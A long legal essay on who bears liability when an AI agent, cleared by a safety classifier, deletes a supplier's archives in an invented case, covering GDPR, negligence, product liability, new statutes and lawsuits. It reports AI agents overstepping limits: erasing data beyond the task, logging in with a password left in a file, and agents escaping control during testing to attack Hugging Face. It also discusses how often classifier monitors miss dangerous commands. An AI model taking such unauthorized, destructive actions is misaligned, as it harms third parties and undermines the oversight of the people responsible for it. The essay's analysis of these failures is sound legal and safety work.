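The employer probably didn't need its customers' consent to back up their records. Consent is one of six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. The others include performing a contract with the person, complying with a legal duty and pursuing a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh. Keeping a spare copy of an order history is a fairly ordinary legitimate interest, and Article 32 requires controllers to be able to restore data after an accident. Health records and other sensitive data need a further justification under Article 9, and explicit consent is one of several. American privacy laws generally don't require consent for an ordinary business backup, although special rules apply to some data, such as medical records.

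The more serious problem is that nobody at the employer had decided to give the records to this storage company. Under Article 28, a controller may use an outside company only if it offers sufficient guarantees of data protection and has a contract with the controller that covers specific points. The storage company's standard terms may well include such a contract, which the AI agent could have concluded when it placed the order. But no one had checked the guarantees. If an administrator had listed the company as a trusted destination, they might have checked the guarantees first, or might just have wanted to stop the classifier from blocking test files. If the company stores the records outside the EU, further conditions apply to the transfer.

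The copying may therefore have been an unauthorized disclosure, and so a personal data breach, even though no customer's consent was missing. If so, the employer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Strong encryption, with a key that the storage company doesn't have, would help show that the risk was low. The 72 hours would probably begin when the engineer reads the session log in the morning.

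## Who bears the loss under present law

Suppose the supplier in the invented case will have to spend $200,000 to recreate its lost archives. The engineer didn't permit the deletion, and probably nobody committed a crime. The supplier may still have a good claim, because most of the law on compensation doesn't depend on whether anyone wanted the harm. For example, a driver who forgets the handbrake has to pay for the shop window the car rolls into, even though the driver didn't mean to break it.

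### Carelessness

To win a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it by failing to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), gives the usual reasons for such a rule, which are that injured people get compensation and that the risk of paying it makes others take precautions.

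The best-known attempt to define reasonable care precisely is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo. The employee responsible for the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Under Hand's test, omitting a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Few precautions work every time, so it is better to compare the burden with how much the precaution reduces the expected loss.

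In United States v. Carroll Towing, Judge Learned Hand held that a barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner had to bear part of its own loss. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

In the invented case, the supplier could accuse several parties of carelessness. The engineer typed a vague instruction and left. Someone at the employer put a password in a file the AI agent could read, and an administrator may have loosened the classifier's rules. The developer released a classifier that it knew would sometimes approve dangerous commands.

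The supplier would also have to show that lost data counts as property damage, because American courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial harm, meaning harm that doesn't follow from an injury to a person or to property. Courts have disagreed about this, mostly in insurance disputes. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of programming from computers after a power cut as physical damage. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software weren't tangible property. The supplier would rely on the Arizona decision, but it couldn't be confident of winning the point.

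### Employers, their staff and their software

An employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it was careful itself. It may also have to pay for conduct it prohibited. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers in writing not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver did so anyway and overturned a competitor's bus. The company had to pay because he was doing his job, even though he did it badly.

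This rule already covers the engineer. Looking after the backup server is the engineer's job, so if the engineer was careless in leaving the AI agent running with that instruction, the employer owes the supplier compensation. The supplier doesn't need to show that a manager did anything wrong.

The outcome is less clear if the engineer was also careful. If a trainee had carelessly deleted the supplier's archives, the employer would have to pay, however well it had trained them. But if an AI agent deletes the same archives and every person involved took reasonable care, the employer may owe nothing in negligence. It would then have reduced its liability by replacing a person with a program, which is the result Ayres and Balkin want to prevent.

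Some argue that employers should be liable for AI agents as they are for employees. The employer chose to use the agent, benefits from its work and can insure against its mistakes, whereas the supplier had no say in that choice. The supplier would also avoid an expensive inquiry into how the model and classifier reached their decisions.

The main obstacle to applying vicarious liability to an AI agent is that the rule transfers responsibility for an employee's wrong, and software can't commit a wrong because it owes no duties. A court could ask whether the act would have been careless if a human employee had done it. That test works well when an agent deletes a stranger's files, but less well for mistakes that no person would make. The "employer" is also harder to identify, because the deployer sets the agent's tasks but the developer determines much of its behaviour and may change it with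 the next release.

No American court appears to have extended the rule this way. The comparison with the trainee is a good reason to change the law, but a court applying current law would probably still look for a careless person.

### Defective products

Under American product liability law, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect even if it took care, but courts have often doubted whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over a chatbot app that she blamed for her son's death. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT, filed on June 1, 2026, includes claims of strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

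One wrong approval wouldn't prove that a classifier was defective. In many states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The supplier might argue that the product should always stop before deleting anything on a machine the user hasn't named. The developer could answer that it had warned its customers and that stopping every time would interrupt much legitimate work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Such a warning would help a developer more against an employer that ignored it than against a supplier that never received it.

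#### The new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies from December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI. Its recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treat software developers and providers of AI systems as manufacturers, but exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

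Under the EU's new product liability rules, manufacturers are responsible even after the sale for defects that arise while the product is under their control, such as a missing security update (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). This fits well with classifiers that approve agents' actions, because developers keep changing their models and rules after customers have started using them.

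The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can presume one if a product obviously malfunctions during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence. So a claimant may win without being able to explain why a classifier approved a command.

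The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) doesn't help the supplier, because Articles 5 and 6 give a right to compensation only to natural persons and exclude the loss of data used for professional purposes. A parent whose AI agent destroys the family's photographs could claim against the developer, and Article 15 prevents the developer's terms of service from removing that right. The directive also ends the old €500 deductible for property damage (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). But a freelance photographer who loses clients' pictures has no claim under the directive.

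The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under them. An AI agent that a customer installed in January 2026 could therefore fall under the new rules if it receives a major new model in January 2027.

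Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which surveyed all 27 states in late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing so. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no public progress.

The Bundestag scheduled its vote on new product liability rules for October 8, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. A press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the law had passed that week. Nicolas (2026) wrote in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules, which include claims for lost data, were due to take effect on December 9. Januschewsky reported on December 4 that the Austrian government still hadn't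 sent a bill to parliament.

The delay matters because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria implements the directive, an Austrian who loses family photographs has to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

The national laws will also differ. Unlike Finland, most states that have published drafts keep the "development risk" defence, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the product. A developer would have trouble using this defence for a classifier's ordinary mistakes, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures showing that their classifiers make them.

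### What developers' terms can and can't shift

How a loss is divided between a developer and its customer depends largely on their contract. In the 2025 version of its consumer terms, Anthropic warned that "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended". In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told users to evaluate output, "including using human review as appropriate", before using it, and capped its own liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Both companies have separate terms for businesses and revise their terms often, so an employer needs to check the version it accepted.

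Human review before use makes sense for a draft letter, which has no effect until somebody sends it. It makes much less sense for a command that an AI agent runs in a mode designed to avoid human review. A customer could fairly complain that the developer sold this mode as a convenience and then blamed the customer for not reviewing the command. But courts usually enforce clear limits on liability between businesses, though many jurisdictions make exceptions for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

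These terms matter most to users who lose their own files. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude destroyed a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code allegedly did comparable damage to a developer's work. Under a cap like OpenAI's, a customer who paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, whatever the files were worth.

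The developer's terms can't limit the supplier's claim, because the supplier never accepted them. They may still affect who pays in the end. If the business terms require the employer to indemnify the developer, the developer can compensate the supplier and then demand the money from the employer.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since January 1, 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It defines AI broadly enough to include most classifiers that approve agents' actions. An employer therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own, and arguing that the classifier approved the action wouldn't help either.

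The employer may still present evidence that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, that its conduct didn't cause the loss, or that someone else was partly at fault. It may also cite its use of a classifier that stops most dangerous commands as evidence of reasonable care. But arguing that it isn't responsible because the classifier made the decision comes very close to the forbidden defence.

The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed an earlier version of the bill. They feared judges would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text largely addresses that concern by listing the evidence a defendant may still use.

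AB 316 is a modest law. According to its analysis, the committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it wouldn't make a claimant's case easier to prove. The supplier still has to show carelessness or some other ground for liability. The law mainly keeps the argument on what people did and could have foreseen.

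### California v. OpenAI

Foreseeability is also central to the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

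Bonta makes two main claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by developing advanced models without them. The second is public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta also accuses the company of giving his office little more than public information, its own blog posts and heavily edited documents.

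He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the nuisance. He also seeks restitution of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, the surrender of any resulting profits, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting every customer who received a misleading statement could produce a far larger sum. The orders about how OpenAI runs its tests may matter more than the penalties.

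OpenAI responded that the state appears to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions. Being singled out isn't much of a legal defence, since a danger that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee. The improvements may persuade a judge to order fewer changes.

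Neither claim requires proof that somebody at OpenAI authorized the attack. The nuisance claim is less certain because courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond traditional cases such as polluted rivers and blocked roads. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to opioid marketing. The California precedent is more favorable to Bonta, particularly in its emphasis on what the companies knew.

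Other states had raised similar concerns on August 3, when the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They stressed that OpenAI had run the test without the classifiers it uses in its products. They demanded that the company preserve its records and stop such tests until it could show they were under control.

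A victory for California wouldn't necessarily compensate anyone whose computer an AI agent had damaged. Penalties go to the government, and restitution returns what the defendant took, which may be much less than the victim lost. A company in Hugging Face's position would normally need its own claim for damages.

No private lawsuit over an act that a classifier approved appears to have become public. The closest is *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed on November 12 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cite incidents in which AI models acted outside human control, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit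 Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Because they are asking for an injunction, not compensation, the case is unlikely to determine who pays when a classifier wrongly approves an action.

### Would a person have stopped it?

The first claimant to sue over a wrong approval will probably argue that a person should have reviewed the action. Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid professional testers is the best available evidence on that argument.

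A research vendor recruited testers for a study they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the purpose and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

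The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had stopped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. The person would have caught six of them, about 5%, and the other 110 got past both. Adding the person to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

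If people had done as well on those 116 commands as they did on the whole set, they would have caught about 16 rather than six. This suggests that people tend to miss the same commands that a classifier misses, so a second check adds less than its average score implies. But six is a small number, and if the 116 results were independent, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

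The study tested reviewers who weren't protecting their own projects, had nothing to lose, and saw the dangerous command among many harmless ones. As their attention declined, the share of dangerous commands they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed steady. An engineer interrupted once a night, with a clear explanation of the pending action, might do much better. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

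Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and a classifier can easily achieve a high block rate by blocking everything. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier rarely blocked ordinary actions, which partly addresses the second concern, but that test used the launch version.

Data from real use also favours the classifier, though by a smaller margin. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

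These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often ordinary sessions cause harm. People also chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks or more experience. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that using a classifier instead of permission prompts is careless in itself.

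#### Why one deletion can differ from the average

A court has to decide whether someone took reasonable care over this deletion, and an average over 1,053 commands can hide large differences between them. If 1,000 of the commands had been obvious attacks on the user's own machine and 53 had involved somebody else's server, a classifier could have missed all 53 and still caught 95% overall. The classifier's miss rate also varies with the test. It missed 17% of real oversteps at launch and 11% of the commands in the tester study. In a trial with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 7% of artificial attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it.

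Under Hand's formula, the care a company owes depends partly on the size of the possible loss. Suppose deleting archives on another company's server has a 1% chance of being a mistake, and the mistake would cause a $200,000 loss. The expected loss is $2,000. A reviewer who catches only 5% of such mistakes reduces it by $100, which is well worth a few minutes of an engineer's time. For a temporary file worth $10, the same review would save half a cent. A company could reasonably let a classifier approve thousands of routine actions alone and still be careless if it allowed an irreversible deletion without human review.

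That only establishes carelessness, and the supplier must also prove causation. It normally has to show that the review would more likely than not have saved the archives. If the reviewer catches only 5% of the classifier's mistakes, the supplier would lose on causation even if a judge agreed that a person should have reviewed the action.

The supplier would therefore need evidence about this engineer and this prompt. If the prompt had read "Permanently delete archives on the supplier's server?", an engineer who knew the supplier would very probably have refused. If it had been a long command ending in a folder name such as "mirror/old", the engineer might well have approved it, like most of the testers. The engineer also knew whose server it was, which is information the classifier may not have had.

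The supplier may do better to point to a precaution that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. An account that could copy files but not delete them would almost always have prevented the deletion, as would a written rule against deleting anything outside the backup server. Because both precautions take little effort to set up and work reliably, their absence helps show both carelessness and causation.

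The employer will reply that its practice was normal, but common practice doesn't settle whether it is liable. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and Garner Health, another Anthropic customer, made the mode the default for all 550 employees. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so an employer that keeps the classifier on is more careful than many. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), however, Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for not supplying radios, even though few owners did at the time. Two of its tugs had lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

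### The lost archives

If the AI agent used the account the supplier gave the employer, the supplier's simplest claim is probably for breach of contract. The supplier's terms forbid automated access, and a party that breaks a contract usually has to pay damages even if it was careful. The employer's best reply is that those terms may also limit the damages. The supplier must also show that the loss was a foreseeable result of the breach, but damage by software is an obvious reason to ban automated access.

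If the password belonged to the supplier's technician, the login didn't happen under the employer's account, so the supplier would have to rely more on negligence. A negligence claim is reasonably strong if someone at the employer knew the password was in the file and left it there, and weaker if only the technician knew.

The supplier may have contributed to its own loss. It gave a copying account the power to delete originals, or employed a technician who left a password behind, and it may have kept no other copy of the archives. In most American states, a court reduces the damages in a negligence case by the plaintiff's share of the blame. If a jury put 25% of the blame on the supplier, the supplier would recover at most $150,000 of its $200,000 loss.

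The employer's and the developer's shares of the remaining loss depend on why the classifier approved the deletion. If an administrator had written an exception to stop the classifier from blocking deletions, the employer disabled a safeguard that would probably have worked, and the developer has a good defence. If the default rules were in force and the classifier misread "free up space", the supplier has a better case against the developer, but would still have to show a defective design or a lack of care. Many claimants would sue both and leave them to argue over the indemnity in the developer's terms.

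The supplier could also sue the engineer personally, since employees remain responsible for their own carelessness. The supplier would gain little, because the employer has to pay for the same wrong and is much more likely to have $150,000.

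## Proposals to assign liability for what AI agents do

Under present law, the supplier in the invented case may have to pay the $200,000 cost of recreating its archives unless it can find somebody who was careless. Legislators and scholars have proposed many changes, which differ mainly in who should pay when no person approved the act. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, asks whether parties that are better able to identify and reduce the risks should bear more of the responsibility. With an AI agent, that ability is divided between the developer, who can improve a classifier for every customer at once, and the people who run the systems involved, who alone can give the agent an account that can't delete anything.

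None of the federal bills on this subject has become law. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Developers who pay even if they were careful

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its description of the bill mentions no need to prove carelessness. On that description, the supplier could recover damages without proving that an engineer was careless or explaining why the classifier approved the deletion.

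If "unintended" means unintended by the developer, the rule covers nearly every harmful act, including a deletion that a malicious user ordered. But if it means unintended by the user, the developer isn't liable when the user wanted the harm. Neither the engineer nor the developer wanted the supplier's archives destroyed, so the developer would probably be liable on either reading. The classifier's approval wouldn't help the developer, since a program's approval doesn't show that a person intended the act.

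Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties, which normally go to the government rather than the injured party. It also calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger rules. The draft is aimed at frontier models, the most advanced ones, so an AI agent built on a small, older model might fall outside it.

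Two other federal bills have a similar regulatory structure, but Hashim and colleagues describe no compensation rule in either. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Either bill might prevent some accidents, but the supplier would still need another law to recover its money.

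Trahan addressed liability in a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Nicholas Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). That could mean removing the need to prove fault, or a more modest change such as better access to a developer's records. The difference could be worth $200,000 to the supplier.

A Rhode Island bill from 2025, Senate Bill 358, worked out the idea in more detail. A developer would be liable to someone who wasn't using its model if two things were true:

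1. The model did something that would have been a legal wrong, such as negligence, if a person had done it.
2. Neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

The developer could not defend itself by showing that it had taken care, but it could do so by showing that a careful person would have done what the model did. The bill did not pass that year, and it was unusual among state bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the dispute over California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had moved later state bills on frontier AI away from liability and towards transparency.

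#### The argument for strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. A company that blasts rock with dynamite, for example, pays for a neighbour's broken windows however carefully it set the charge. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the law should treat developing and releasing the most advanced AI systems similarly. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a Senate hearing on September 30, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

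The economic argument for strict liability is strongest where carelessness is hard to prove. Suppose a classifier's mistakes cost strangers $10 million a year. A stricter version would halve that harm but cost the developer $3 million in lost sales, because it would interrupt more legitimate work. If the developer pays for all the harm, it adopts the stricter version because its total cost falls from $10 million to $8 million. If it pays only when a claimant proves carelessness, and claimants succeed in a fifth of cases, the same change raises its cost from $2 million to $4 million. The developer then saves money by keeping the looser classifier, even though the stricter one would reduce the combined cost to the developer and strangers by $2 million.

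The best objection to making the developer liable is that it doesn't choose the customer's passwords, accounts or tasks. If the developer always pays, an employer has less reason to find out whether its AI agent can delete a supplier's files. Supporters can reply that the developer could charge careless customers more or require them by contract to give the agent accounts with limited access. The Rhode Island bill also released the developer when the user should have foreseen the harm. These answers work well for a company that hosts its model and knows its customers, but badly for one that publishes a model for anyone to download, because it can't monitor how strangers use the model or add a better classifier to their copies.

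### Makers of a defective product

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compares an AI system to a toy car. If the car breaks and injures a child, the parents can sue its maker, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. According to the bill's findings, reproduced by Congress.wiki, unpredictable liability harms businesses as well as the public.

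The proposed AI LEAD Act would let a claimant sue a developer for a defective design, a missing warning, or a broken express promise about the product, or under strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Strict liability is narrower here than in Weil's proposal, because the claimant must still show a defect. The deployer would be liable for unauthorized modifications or misuse, and could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer was available and solvent. The bill's section headings, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, refer to harm to a "business or consumer", whereas the EU's new product liability rules don't compensate companies.

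Under this approach, the classifier's approval could be evidence against the developer. If the classifier treated "free up space on the backup server" as permission to erase a supplier's archives, the supplier could argue that the classifier was part of the product and had failed at its main job. The developer would answer that a reasonably safe product can still make mistakes, and that its classifier stops dangerous commands far more often than people do.

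The bill handles a badly chosen setting less well. Suppose the employer's administrator had written an exception that allowed deletions. The product would have worked as its developer described, so a defect would be hard to show. The administrator would also have used a setting that the developer provided for this purpose, which hardly looks like an unauthorized modification. The supplier might then be unable to hold either company liable under the act and have to prove negligence instead.

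A separate title of the bill deals with "unconscionable liability limitations", which could put some developers' caps on damages in doubt. This would protect small customers who can't negotiate. But a broad ban on such terms would weaken the reply to the main objection against strict liability, because that reply depends partly on developers being able to shift costs to careless customers by contract.

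Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, repeats the AI LEAD Act's headings on developers and deployers. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would also impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state AI rules but let states provide stronger protections.

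Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would move liability in the opposite direction. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals who use AI would stay legally responsible for errors in their work, while developers could gain protection, according to The Independent. PYMNTS reported that the immunity would apply only if licensed professionals used the product and the developer published its key design specifications and a model card, a document describing the model. A doctor who reads an AI system's suggested diagnosis can reject it before a patient comes to harm. The engineer was asleep and had no such opportunity, and many people who look after servers hold no professional licence.

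### Whoever controls the AI agent

In October 2020, the European Parliament recommended a regulation that would have made "operators" of AI systems liable. A frontend operator was anyone who had some control over the risk of running the system and benefited from running it. A backend operator was anyone who defined the technology's features, provided continuing support, and kept some control. In the invented case, the employer would be a frontend operator and the developer would probably be a backend operator.

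Operators of systems on a high-risk list would have been liable even if they had been careful. Their liability would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or certain other losses. They would have had to carry insurance, and their main defence would have been force majeure, an extraordinary event outside their control. For other systems, the law would have presumed fault unless the operator proved that it had taken due care. If several operators were liable, the victim could have claimed the whole sum from any of them. The operator that paid could then have recovered the others' shares, based on each one's degree of control.

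Control over an AI agent changes from one action to the next, which makes liability hard to assign. The engineer wrote the task, an administrator may have changed a rule, and the developer may have updated the classifier that afternoon. A small business might also have to pay first for a fault in a model it can't inspect. The Parliament's proposal let the operators dispute their shares after the victim had been paid, which works well as long as both companies have money.

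#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission chose a milder approach in the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022. Claimants would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but the directive would have made this easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. They could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output if the claimant showed three things:

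1. The defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
3. The output had caused the damage.

For systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could always rebut the presumption.

The directive would have protected businesses as well as individuals, but it might not have helped the supplier much. A claim based on the missing human review would probably fail the second test, because a tired reviewer would seldom have caught the classifier's mistake. The presumption would have been more useful where the developer had skipped a safety test and only the developer's records could show whether that test would have exposed the problem.

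The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, and describes renewed calls for legislation. One concern is harm during testing, before a company offers a system to customers. The EU's new product liability rules cover products already on the market or in service, so they may not cover a model that escapes from a laboratory test.

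#### The UK Law Commission

In July 2025 the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, published a discussion paper called *AI and the Law*. The commission warned of "liability gaps", in which an AI system causes harm but no person is legally responsible. It discussed problems such as proving causation and finding a relevant mental state. It raised legal personality for AI as a possible radical response, but did not recommend a new liability rule. The commission has also taken on a review of British product liability law, which dates from 1987.

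The Law Commission of England and Wales's earlier work on self-driving cars is more concrete. In 2022, it and its Scottish counterpart recommended that a person in the driving seat should not be guilty of a driving offence for how the car drives itself, and that a company that had vouched for the car's safety should answer to a regulator instead. Parliament adopted much of this plan in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The plan works because a regulator decides in advance which vehicles can drive themselves and under what conditions. Nobody has made a comparable decision about an AI agent that can both maintain servers and book flights.

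### Compulsory insurance

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It can also recover from a policyholder who made a forbidden change to the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

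Under a similar law, the employer's insurer in the invented case would pay the supplier within months, even though a classifier had approved the action. The insurer would then examine the classifier's settings and decide whether to try to recover the money from the developer. The reason for the approval would affect who paid in the end.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, partly because a very large accident could cost more than any company owns. Without insurance, a small firm can expose strangers to a $100 million loss while risking only the $2 million it has in the bank. An insurer that would have to pay the full amount has a reason to inspect the firm's precautions and charge more if they are inadequate.

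Insurers prefer risks that are familiar and independent of one another, such as house fires in different cities. A faulty update to a popular classifier could produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers have little experience of such losses. A legal requirement to buy cover could therefore amount to a ban if nobody would sell it.

Supporters of mandatory insurance can point to nuclear power, where American law combines private insurance for each plant with a shared pool that all operators must pay into after a large accident. That system required an act of Congress and a limit on the industry's liability. Starting by requiring modest cover for ordinary property damage would be more practical, though it would leave catastrophic losses largely uninsured.

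### Penalties for reckless design or release

On September 29, 2026, Hawley announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He told the hearing the next day that if a company recklessly makes a product that shuts down a hospital's emergency room or a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced legislation that would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The senators argue that liability gives companies more incentive to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

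A classifier's approval would matter more under a recklessness rule than under any of the stricter rules, because switching the classifier off after a warning can help prove recklessness.

The criminal part is difficult because, as Ohm said at the hearing, hacking laws often require proof of intent and were written with human perpetrators in mind. Roll Call describes Hawley's bill as applying hacking penalties to AI companies, or to users who deploy an AI agent to commit crimes. A user who does that already has the necessary intent. To hold a company in OpenAI's position in July criminally liable, Congress would have to change the mental state the law requires for the entry itself. It could, for example, make it a crime to run an AI agent while knowing of a serious and unjustified risk that it will break into other people's computers, if the agent then does so and causes major damage.

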